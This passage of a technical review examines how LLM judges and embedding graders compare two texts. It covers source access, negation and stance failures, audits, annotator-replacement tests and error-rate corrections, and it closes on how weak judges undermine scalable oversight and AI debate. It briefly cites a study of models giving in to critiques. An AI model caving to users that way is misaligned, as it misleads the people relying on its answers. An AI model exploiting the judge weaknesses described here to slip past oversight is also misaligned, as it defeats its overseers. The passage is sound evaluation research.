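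A language model also has background knowledge, K, from its training. The bound then becomes I(Y; B, K), so K helps as far as it overlaps with A. A judge doesn't need to see an encyclopedia article on Paris to know that "Paris is the capital of Germany" contradicts it. But K doesn't help with a report that the council wrote after the model's training or never published. K can even lead the judge to the wrong label. If the report gives a wrong figure and a summary gives the true one, the summary contradicts the report, but a judge that relied on its own knowledge would accept it.

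### What the source adds

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), from the company Hosho, measured in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* how far an LLM judge's background knowledge can replace the source. They gave judges the same prompt with and without the material that the graded text had to respect, such as a news article or retrieved passages. They used seven public datasets and three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that the retrieved passages didn't settle the question. A judge that hadn't seen the passages found nothing wrong with this answer in three runs, while the judge that had seen them pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

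On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have checked against documents, the three judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The scores without the document are only a little above chance, so the judges' background knowledge was a poor substitute for it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but scored only 0.012 higher without the document.

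A better judge did help on another dataset, RAGTruth, once it had the source. In RAGTruth, people have marked each passage of an answer that the source doesn't support. Without the source, the judges' F1 for finding these passages was between 0.19 and 0.22. With the source, it was 0.34 for Gemini, 0.38 for Haiku and 0.48 for Opus.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the source helps most with errors that depend on it. Before scoring, they rated 49 types of error by how much of the evidence lies outside the graded text. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain in recall from seeing the source. Recall rose by 21 points on average for errors whose evidence lies entirely outside the text and fell by 10 points for errors visible in the text alone. This matches the distinction between relational and content judgments, but part of the pattern comes from two sets of translations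 from English, where seeing the original sentence lowered recall by 7 and 11 points. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.58, below the 0.6 the researchers had set as a pass mark.

That was one of 83 predictions the researchers wrote down before the experiments. They tested 81, of which 32 met their pass marks and 50 went in the predicted direction. The difference between blind and informed judges held up well, but most of the numerical predictions from information theory failed. The predictions are in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check when they were written.

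### Extra material that misleads a judge

Developers often have a reference answer for each test item, and they can give it to the judge either with the source or in its place. Kumar and colleagues tried both with Gemini as the judge on FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people have labeled each sentence as correct or not. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
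|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The blind judge erred mainly by objecting to correct sentences. Showing it the article prevented many of these false alarms, but adding the reference summary brought most of them back. Such errors matter when a system acts on the judge's complaints. In separate experiments by the same researchers, systems that revised their answers on a blind judge's advice often did worse.

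A likely reason is that a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. If the reference for a council report covers lost trade but leaves out diverted buses, nothing in it supports a correct sentence about buses. The judge seems to have compared each summary with the reference instead of with the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that two short texts of the same kind are easier to compare than a sentence and a long article, but they didn't test this explanation.

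The reference helped when each question had one correct answer. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a set of correct and invented answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when given only the question, 0.852 when also given the supporting passage, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead of the passage. Some of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer mostly repeats the reference.

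The blind judge's balanced accuracy on these items rose from 0.645 to 0.790 when the question was removed, although Kumar and colleagues had predicted a fall. The judge flagged 54 percent of correct answers when it saw the question and 20 percent when it didn't. The question may have led the judge to generate its own answer and mark down any other, but the two prompts also differed in wording. A score of 0.790 is surprisingly high for a judge with neither the question nor the source, and it suggests that many of the invented answers can be recognized from their text alone. On RAGTruth, adding the question made almost no difference to blind judges. These results don't show that judges can do without the question in general, because the labels here depend on the source, while judging whether an answer is responsive requires the question.

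A judge can also rely on its own knowledge instead of a text it has been given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade against them. The judges became much less reliable because they followed their own knowledge, and common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o and suggests that it may be stronger in newer models, though this is inferred from GPT-5.2's results on other tasks. A judge that overrules a wrong reference is no longer judging whether the answer matches it, even though the judge may well have the facts right. It will also overrule a correct reference when its own knowledge is out of date.

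A proposed label may also distract a grader. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied judges that check whether two database entries refer to the same thing. For example, one entry for "The Fast and the Furious" is about the 2001 film and another is about the whole series. An alignment system labels each pair "match" or "non-match", and the judge scores that decision from 0 to 10. Switching only the label moved scores by more than two points in 53 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset. Scores from Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three judges, changed most.

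The label clearly affects the score, as it should, because the judge is rating the decision and even a perfect judge would change its score when the decision switched from right to wrong. Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge this and also measured how often scores followed the label, rising when it became "match" and falling when it became "non-match". If half of the original labels are "match" and all are correct, a perfect judge would lower its score after every switch and so follow the label in exactly half of the pairs. With a detailed prompt, the measured share was at or below about half in 13 of 15 conditions. The clearest sign of undue influence came from a dataset with nearly identical names, where scores followed the label in 70 to 80 percent of one system's pairs when the prompt gave little guidance.

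Other results in the study are more worrying but harder to interpret. With the label visible, the chance that a correct decision scored higher than an incorrect one ranged from 12 to 87 percent. When the models predicted matches without seeing a label, they ranked matches above non-matches 98 to 100 percent of the time for one of the two alignment systems. But this second test changed the task as well as hiding the label, and its non-matches were random pairs of entries, which are usually easy to recognize. The judges' scores also correlated strongly with those of two human annotators (0.86 to 0.92), which is hard to reconcile with a general failure to tell good decisions from bad ones.

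### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge needs only the parts of the source that can change the label. According to Kumar and colleagues, it can treat two sources as the same if every possible answer would get the same label under both. For example, a judge checking claims about Main Street's takings can treat two versions of the council report as the same if they differ only in their section on street lighting.

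One experiment tested how little of the source a judge needs. For 166 answers from RAGTruth, Gemini received only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11 percent of the source. Its recall was 0.908, or 98 percent of the 0.927 it reached with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which is why the result missed the pass mark.

Recall overstates how important the selected sentences were for finding errors. When the researchers removed them and left the other 89 percent of the source, recall was still 0.870, or 94 percent of the full figure. A judge tends to flag claims it finds no support for, and some of those claims are real errors. But false alarms nearly tripled without the selected sentences. In another test, giving the judge a source that belonged to a different answer raised recall from 0.607 with no source to 0.761, but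 it also raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

These recall figures also depend on a small language model that decides whether a complaint identifies a marked error. On a larger sample, by this model's count, the blind judge found 65 percent of the errors and the informed judge found 91 percent. A stricter rule based on quoted text gave 95 and 92 percent, because judges score higher under that rule when they quote a lot. The LLM-AggreFact results don't have this problem, since each claim has its own label.

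### Encoding the texts separately or together

A grader that has both texts still has to compare them. With separate encoding, a model f turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, before the texts meet. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

cos(A, B) = f(A) · f(B) / (‖f(A)‖ ‖f(B)‖).

With joint encoding, the model reads both texts as one input, and its attention mechanism lets the representation of words in one text depend on words in the other. LLM judges work this way whenever both texts are in the prompt. The cross-attention in Li and Scarton's stance grader is a compromise between joint and separate encoding.

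Separate encoding is popular because it takes less compute than joint encoding. To compare 1,000 claims with a million arguments, it needs 1,001,000 runs of the model, one for each text, and the remaining work is simple arithmetic. Joint encoding needs a billion runs, one for each pair.

However, texts with opposite meanings can get nearly the same vector. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check meant to flag rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. One instruction told staff to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness, and the rewrite told them to administer it. The cosine was 0.9608, far above the 0.60 threshold below which the check raises an alarm.

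A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two vectors of length 1 are identical except for one component of size s, which has opposite signs in the two. Their cosine is

(1 − s²) − s² = 1 − 2s².

A cosine of 0.9608 then gives s² = 0.02. The difference between giving the drug and withholding it would account for 2 percent of the squared length. Everything the instructions share, such as the drug, the participants and the symptom, would account for the other 98 percent. Longer sentences share even more. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

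People also tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but rephrase it by changing most of the words. In Frias's data, the average word overlap (Jaccard index) with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full rewrites with the same meaning. A grader that measures overlap will therefore often score the reversal higher. The software check in the audit accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also missed all 56 changes of meaning.

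The vectors can still contain useful information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the best two of nine encoder set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79 to 90 percent of the time. These figures are rough because each task had only ten pairs of each kind. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for models that match captions with images. Adding "not" moved the caption's vector in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflected the change poorly. By the data-processing inequality, each step can lose information. The vector may leave out part of the text, and the cosine reduces two long vectors to one number.

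Some developers grade an answer by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer. Frias tested one such tool, from the software library LlamaIndex, at its default threshold of 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 43 and 85 percent of wrong answers. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by only 0.025 to 0.175, a balanced accuracy of 0.51 to 0.59.

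### Architecture and training

Stance causes the same trouble as negation. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, noted that sentence embeddings group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested embedding models on retrieving arguments for or against a claim, using queries that combined the claim with an instruction such as "Find arguments supporting". For the strongest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7 percent of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. If there were equal numbers of arguments for and against a claim, a model that matched only the topic would retrieve the wrong side about 50 percent of the time.

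Training the model on pairs of opposing arguments cut this error to 2.0 percent, so separate encoding can represent stance when the model is trained to do so. However, on another dataset, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. More varied training examples reduced this side effect.

Joint encoding didn't help by itself. When Sparacino and colleagues used a standard joint model to reorder the arguments that the untrained embedding model had found, the stance error fell only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent. When they used it to reorder the trained embedding model's results, the error rose from 2.0 to 35.3 percent. The joint model could compare every word of the query with every word of the argument, but nothing suggests that it had been trained to put stance before topic.

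A test of negation better separates the effect of joint encoding from the effect of training. In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) collected pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query matching each document. A model passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking passes 25 percent of the time, while a model that ignores the negation and always prefers the same document never passes. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models.

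| How the model compares query and document | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | 6.5% | 39.0% |
| Joint encoding | 24.9% | 65.2% |
| LLM given the query and both documents | 11.4% | 77.3% |

The models RepLlama and RankLlama are closely comparable because they share a base model, size and training dataset. RepLlama, which encodes the texts separately, scored 13.0 percent, while RankLlama, which encodes them jointly, scored 31.6 percent. Joint encoding seems to help, but RankLlama was still only slightly better than chance. The best joint model had 278 million parameters, compared with RankLlama's 7 billion, and van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that its training data covered negation better. The LLMs were also given both documents at once, which made the difference between the documents easier to detect. The best LLM was OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model.

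### When a small entailment model is enough

Comparing an answer with its source doesn't always require an LLM. Kumar and colleagues built a grader from DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model trained on natural language inference (NLI) that encodes premise and hypothesis together. The grader checks the claims in an answer against sentences in the source and assembles the results into a graph whose links mark relations such as support and conflict. It then looks for patterns that indicate an error, such as a claim without support, and lists the evidence for each error it flags.

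On 390 answers from RAGTruth, the graph's recall was 0.927 and the informed LLM judge's was 0.915. Despite their similar recall, neither grader was dependable, because the graph raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer and the LLM raised 7.5. Most of the graph's performance came from how the system combined the checks, since the same entailment model reached a recall of only 0.64 when it compared claims and source directly. The entailment model gave claims with a marked error a median score of 0.986, almost as high as the 0.995 for error-free claims.

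The graph failed on HaluEval's summaries. It flagged 96 percent of those with invented content but also 92 percent of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Summaries condense and rephrase their sources, and the entailment model treated paraphrases as unsupported. On LLM-AggreFact, the graph scored 0.621. Small size isn't the main obstacle, because MiniCheck, a small model trained to check facts against documents, has a published score of 0.750 on the full dataset.

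Frias also tried replacing the cosine check on rewritten instructions with a small entailment model. The model ranked a faithful rewrite above a changed one 83 percent of the time on one set of instructions and 53 percent of the time on a set from a separate writing session. A small entailment model can be enough when claims stay close to the source's wording and each depends on a few sentences, but a developer would need to test it on the kind of text it will be used on.

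### How much of the gap is missing input

The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly separate errors caused by missing input from errors that remain when the judge sees the source. A blind judge's shortfall is 1 minus its balanced accuracy. The last column gives the share of that shortfall that disappeared with the source visible.

| Dataset | Blind | Informed | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
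| LLM-AggreFact | 0.575 | 0.795 | 52% |
| FRANK | 0.565 | 0.769 | 47% |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.645 | 0.852 | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 | 6% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.689 | 0.700 | 4% |

Showing the judge the source removed about half of the shortfall on three datasets and almost none on the other two, where the gains were within the margin of error. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the documents behind HaluEval's summaries were too long for the judge to use. Asking the judge to restate the source before grading lowered its score from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Errors in the reference labels probably account for some of the remaining shortfall on every dataset, so the judge's share is smaller than the table implies.

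This split applies to judges that would otherwise work without the source. In most of the earlier comparisons between content and relational labels, the graders already had both texts. Ding and colleagues gave the models both posts on X, and the systems in the SemEval task received both the question and the answer. Missing input can explain little of the gap there, except where the pair needs more context. Including the interviewer's full turn helped the LLMs in one SemEval study, so some of what looks like poor comparison may still be due to missing context.

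## Testing and improving a relational grader

A grader that receives two texts may not compare them, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does. A developer can find out by changing one text at a time and checking whether the label changes when it should. For example, if a grader labels whether a reply (B) agrees with a post about Main Street (A), the developer can change the post while keeping the reply fixed, then do the reverse.

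### Auditing the grader

The first step is to define the relation in writing, including its direction and its borderline cases. Here the rule might be that reply B agrees with post A if it supports A's main proposal. The rule should also determine the label for replies that support half of the proposal, quote it without comment, or back it for an unrelated reason. Each borderline case should be paired with a replacement for A that would change the label while B stays the same. If nobody can write one, the label depends on B alone, and a grader that ignores A isn't making a mistake.

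The next step is to collect labels from at least three people who see both texts. They shouldn't see the grader's label, since visible labels shifted LLM judges' scores and may sway people too. A separate group labels B alone, which also identifies the target-dependent items. If the grader matches the people who saw only B better than the people who saw both texts, it probably gives A too little weight. This comparison should use only items where the people who saw both texts agree, because some items support several labels.

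The next test is to run a grader on each text alone. As the NLI results showed, a one-text score close to the full grader's is a warning, but not proof, that the full grader also relies on one text. Counting how often the full grader repeats the one-text grader's mistakes is more informative. A low one-text score doesn't prove that the full grader is good either, because it could still use a shortcut that needs both texts, such as word overlap.

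The next step is to run the full grader again with A blanked out. If its labels on target-dependent items mostly stay the same, as they did for denials in Li and Scarton's test, the grader may not be using A. However, a grader may fall back on the most common label when A is missing, which will often match its earlier answer by chance. Comparing the share of unchanged labels with the share that the label frequencies alone would produce helps account for these matches.

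Replacing A with another post on the same topic avoids the oddity of a blank text, and the swap is harder to detect from word overlap than a swap to a different topic. If half of the replacement posts take the opposite side, about half of the labels should change. A label that stays the same may still be correct, so people need to relabel at least a sample of the new pairs.

The most demanding test makes a small edit to A that should flip the label, such as changing "close Main Street to cars" to "keep Main Street open to cars". Srikanth and Rudinger made such edits for NLI and for a task in which the grader decides whether a new sentence makes a statement more or less likely. For example, if a concert is in a dark hall, "Blackout curtains cover the windows" makes it less likely that the concert is at night, but more likely that it is during the day. On 300 such edits, a RoBERTa model was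 right 75 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent on ordinary items.

When a grader gets an edited item wrong, the edit may not have changed the label for most readers, so someone who hasn't seen the intended label should check the item. The edit can also introduce a new cue. Srikanth and Rudinger checked for this with a simple word-counting model, which scored only 24 percent on the edited items. Including edits that shouldn't change the label also helps, because otherwise a grader that changes its answer after any edit would do well.

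The table shows why one test isn't enough. It gives the expected effect on the label for three kinds of grader.

| Change to the post | Uses only the reply | Matches words | Compares positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post on another topic | No change | Change | Change |
| Opposite post on the same topic | No change | Often no change | Change |
| Small edit that reverses the position | No change | Usually no change | Change |
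| Rewording with the same position | No change | Possible change | No change |

A final check is to report results separately for target-dependent items. A large drop on these items suggests that the grader relies on the reply, but these items may also be harder for people or have a different mix of labels. Reporting human agreement for each group and scores for each label helps rule out these explanations. Each group also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports an audit with a false-positive rate of 33 percent, but the rate came from 21 responses, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 17 to 55 percent.

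### Deciding whether an LLM can replace annotators

A grader that passes the audit may still be worse than another human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that annotator and the LLM each agree with the others.

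For annotator j, let a be the share of items on which the LLM agrees with the other annotators at least as well as j does, and let b be the share on which j does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both. The LLM beats j if a is significantly greater than

b − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

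An LLM could pass without comparing the texts if it usually gave the most common score. In a set of news summaries, experts rated qualities including consistency with the article, and gave the top score for consistency 89 percent of the time. Mistral 7B, the weakest LLM on most of the other datasets, was the only one to pass on consistency, because it also gave the top score very often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases and testing each quality separately.

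Their test also needs the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourcing. An extension from November 2026 removes this requirement. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, repeatedly draw a sample of items with three human labels each, replace one label per item with the LLM's, and measure how much agreement changes. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which gives less credit for always choosing the common label. The LLM passes if, in at least 95 percent of the samples, agreement in the mixed panel is above

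α_h − 0.1 × (1 − α_h),

where α_h is agreement among the people. In other words, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. On ChaosNLI, a set of NLI items that people often dispute, α_h was 0.28, so agreement in the mixed panel could fall to about 0.21.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination, although trying several prompts on the same items gives an LLM extra chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every LLM passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88 percent of the LLMs that were better than the annotators and less than 5 percent of those that were worse.

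The test is uninformative when people hardly agree. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the LLM shares with people. If hurried annotators count every quotation as an endorsement, an LLM that does the same will pass.

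A model can also pass the test on a whole dataset but fail it on part of the data. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four LLMs passed overall, but three of them failed when Omar and colleagues compared them only with Latinx annotators. A relational grader could similarly pass because most items don't require the other text, so developers should repeat the test on only the items that do.

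### How grader errors distort rates

Developers often use a grader to estimate a rate, such as how often a chatbot endorses a false claim. Suppose the grader has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.80 and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.15. If π is the true rate, the grader will report

TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

If 100 of 1,000 replies are endorsements, the grader flags 80 of them and 135 of the other replies, so the reported rate is 21.5 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. If the true rate doubles to 20 percent, the reported rate rises to 28 percent, an increase of less than a third.

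Solving for π gives a standard correction from epidemiology:

π = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction converts an uncorrected rate of 21.5 percent to 10 percent (0.065 / 0.65), and 28 percent to 20 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and derives when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. This grader overstates true rates below 43 percent and understates higher ones.

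The correction needs many human labels. With 100 labeled endorsements and 100 labeled non-endorsements, their formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 20 percent around the corrected rate of 10 percent, even if the grader labels an unlimited number of replies. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate, so narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 1,000 labeled non-endorsements.

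Error rates estimated from relational labels can also depend on very few errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar, then corrected for the grader's errors across 65,704 pairs. The false positive rate of 3.2 percent came from three errors on 94 pairs, so one more error would have raised it by about one percentage point.

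The labeled items also have to resemble the ones the grader will see. Crayton's grader, which flagged unsupported claims about things that don't exist, had an F1 of 0.67 on a sample with many difficult responses and 0.92 on a balanced one. The edited and swapped pairs from an audit help find faults in the grader, but they can't be used to estimate its TPR and FPR on ordinary replies.

If the grader never flags anything, there is nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23.

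### When the correction makes a comparison worse

Suppose two chatbots each endorse the claim in 10 percent of their replies, but the second quotes it more often in order to reject it. The grader mistakes some quotations for endorsements, so its FPR is 0.15 for the first chatbot and 0.25 for the second. It reports 21.5 percent for the first and

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 30.5 percent

for the second. If the developer measured the error rates only on the first chatbot and uses them for both, the corrected rate for the second is

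(0.305 − 0.15) / 0.65 = 23.8 percent.

The true difference is zero, but the uncorrected difference is 9 points, and dividing by TPR − FPR increases it to 13.8 points. With the second chatbot's own FPR, the correction gives 0.055 / 0.55, or 10 percent. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains that equal error rates only rescale a comparison, whereas unequal ones distort it in other ways.

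Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which the distortion reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting the scores using the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Their true positive rate minus false positive rate was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

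Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left confidence intervals about 100 points wide. Another method bases its estimate on human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine it. This method got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. No correction can make the comparison fully reliable when the judge is this poor.

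Crayton looked for the same problem across six ways of prompting a model. The grader's false positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent, but each prompt had so few responses that the differences could be due to chance. A set of 300 matched cases gives better evidence. According to the grader, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised its rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt, while the reference labels showed a rise of only 2.3 points. The reference labels came from another LLM, so the gap measures disagreement between two graders, not the first grader's error.

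For another pair of prompts, Crayton corrected each prompt's rate using error rates specific to that prompt, measured on 48 responses. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. It is usually better to have people label matched samples from both systems and compare those labels directly.

### Describing the texts and quoting evidence

Developers who train their own graders can use prompt reconstruction, or they can give less weight to examples whose labels can be predicted from one text alone, as in product-of-experts training. Neither method reliably solves the problem. Developers who prompt an LLM to grade can change how it reaches a verdict.

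A developer can have the LLM describe each text before it judges the relation, which helps show whether an error began as a misreading. But the models on MMDS-Bench often described both messages well and still chose the wrong relation, and asking a judge to restate a source lowered the judge's score in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects. It lowered results in 45 percent of Calderon and colleagues' comparisons, and the LLMs in Omar and colleagues' study passed slightly less often with it (35.3 percent) than with a plain prompt (37.3 percent).

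More detailed instructions may change which errors a judge makes without reducing their number. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with a long one for judging whether answers were accurate. Judgments were correct 96.6 percent of the time with the basic prompt and 96.0 percent with the long one. The published shares imply that wrongly accepted answers fell from about 330 to 249, while wrongly rejected ones rose from about 76 to 226. A developer who edits the prompt therefore has to measure the true and false positive rates again, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed.

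Another option is to require a quotation for every verdict. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the text, which exposes invented evidence. But a real quotation doesn't show that the text endorses the quoted words. Requiring evidence may also make a judge miss relations that a text only implies. No study here measures the benefit of this requirement on its own, and the only one that told a judge to demand support from the text combined that instruction with a debate.

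### Using label probabilities

An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a developer can read the probability of each label instead of seeing only the most probable one. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, did this for pairs of arguments, with the labels "attack", "support" and "unrelated". They accepted attack or support only if its probability was above 0.5, and so greater than the other two combined. A higher threshold would yield fewer relations, presumably with fewer false positives and more misses.

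They compared this method with an ordinary prompted verdict on ten debates, using Qwen2.5 7B. They counted how often each method reported a speaker attacking their own argument or supporting an opponent's, since speakers seldom do either.

| | Label probabilities | Prompted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the same speaker's arguments | 7.17% of attacks | 17.75% of attacks |
| Support for another speaker's arguments | 1.08% of supports | 14.93% of supports |

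Using the probabilities gave more plausible results, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. The model was told who made each argument, and a grader that labeled every pair from the names alone could score a perfect zero on both rows. Speakers also sometimes concede a point, so a correct grader may not score zero. The method found an attack or a support in about 80 percent of pairs, which seems high, and there were no human labels to check it against. The method needs little extra computation but requires access to the model's probabilities.

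### Debate among several models

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested debate between models on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. A manager model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first estimated how likely one statement was to support the other, attack it or do neither. Two more copies of Flash then argued for the two most likely labels, with two turns each. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro read the debate and chose the label, with instructions to penalize links that the text didn't support and to answer "none" if neither side gave enough evidence.

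| Method | Macro-F1 | F1 on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, plain prompt | 0.549 | 0.340 |
| Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.560 | 0.327 |
| Pro, no debate | 0.578 | 0.412 |
| Debate on every pair | 0.561 | 0.378 |
| Debate on uncertain pairs only | 0.585 | 0.427 |

Debating every pair was worse than asking Pro. Debate corrected 249 of the manager's labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. When the manager was confident, it was usually right, and the debate gave the judge a plausible case for a wrong label.

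The best result came from debating only the 14 percent of pairs on which the manager's confidence was 70 percent or less. These debates corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong. The improvement over Pro alone was only 0.007, which Baba and Chudziak didn't test for statistical significance, and the test set had just 42 attacks. They also chose the 70 percent threshold on the test pairs, which probably inflates the result. They didn't try sending the hard pairs to Pro without a debate, so some of the improvement over the manager may come from using a stronger model on those pairs.

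A full debate takes six model calls per pair, compared with one for a plain prompt. Using debate only for uncertain pairs lowers the average to about 1.7 calls.

Voting is a simpler way to combine judgments. In Omar and colleagues' study, a majority vote over several prompts raised the share of passes from 37.3 to 41.3 percent. But voting helps only when the voters make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges the 12 items that a specialized grader got wrong most confidently on each of several datasets. On all but one dataset, the judges repeated the error in 30 to 36 of their 36 verdicts, compared with the 14 to 20 predicted by the study's baseline. Some of these may be errors in the reference labels, but where the judges are wrong, a majority vote would confirm the mistake.

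## Consequences for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. Most of the questions an overseer asks are about how two texts relate, such as whether an output follows the instruction, whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it, whether a critique identifies a real flaw, and whether the stated reasoning supports the answer. A grader that judges tone and topic well but relations between texts poorly is of little use for answering any of these questions.

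It is harder still to tell whether an assistant agrees with a user because the user said so, since a single conversation can't show this. As with hints in reasoning traces, an overseer has to compare the reply with what the assistant tells someone who holds the opposite view. The result can also depend on the judge. *RAudit* (2026) examined whether five models improved their answers after a critique or just gave in to it, and used both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to grade the same 1,000 cases. Three of the five models received different verdicts from the two judges.

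### The comparisons inside a debate

Debate is one of the best-known proposals for scalable oversight. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). In another version, one system proposes an answer and the other criticizes it.

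Suppose the question is whether the last closure of Main Street hurt its shops. The proposer says that it did and quotes a council report saying "takings fell by a third". The critic objects that the figure covers the whole region. The proposer replies that a later page gives the same figure for Main Street. The judge has to compare two texts at every step.

| Texts to compare | Possible error |
|---|---|
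| Answer and question | Accepting an answer about traffic |
| Quotation and report | Accepting words that the report doesn't contain |
| Quotation and claim | Accepting a regional figure as evidence about one street |
| Objection and the proposer's argument | Accepting an objection to something the proposer never said |
| Objection and answer | Rejecting the answer over a flaw that doesn't affect it |
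| Reply and objection | Accepting a reply that changes the subject |

A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the report, but the other comparisons require reading. The judging criteria in the debaters' prompt from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also call for such comparisons. They include a clear connection between evidence and conclusions, effective responses to the judge's questions, and deductions for misrepresented evidence.

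Judging whether a quotation supports a claim needs its own rules. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had an LLM judge decide whether quotations from clinical guidelines supported the claims that cited them. The judge had to treat the quotation as the only evidence, and one contradicted point outweighed any amount of support elsewhere. When a claim fell short, the judge had to decide whether it overstated a point in the quotation or added a new one. If a council reports that takings fell by a third, "takings fell by half" overstates the figure, while "takings fell by a third and two shops closed" adds a new point.

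Judging a critique is easy for a grader that already knows the flaw. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed flawed claims, and a human annotator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each checked 100 of the reviews against a description of the real flaw. They agreed on 95, for a kappa of 0.90. All 100 reviews raised some concern, but by the annotator's count only 44 identified the actual flaw. An overseer who doesn't know the flaw therefore learns nothing from the fact that a critic objected, and lacks the description that made Claude so accurate a judge.

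### Claims that go beyond their evidence

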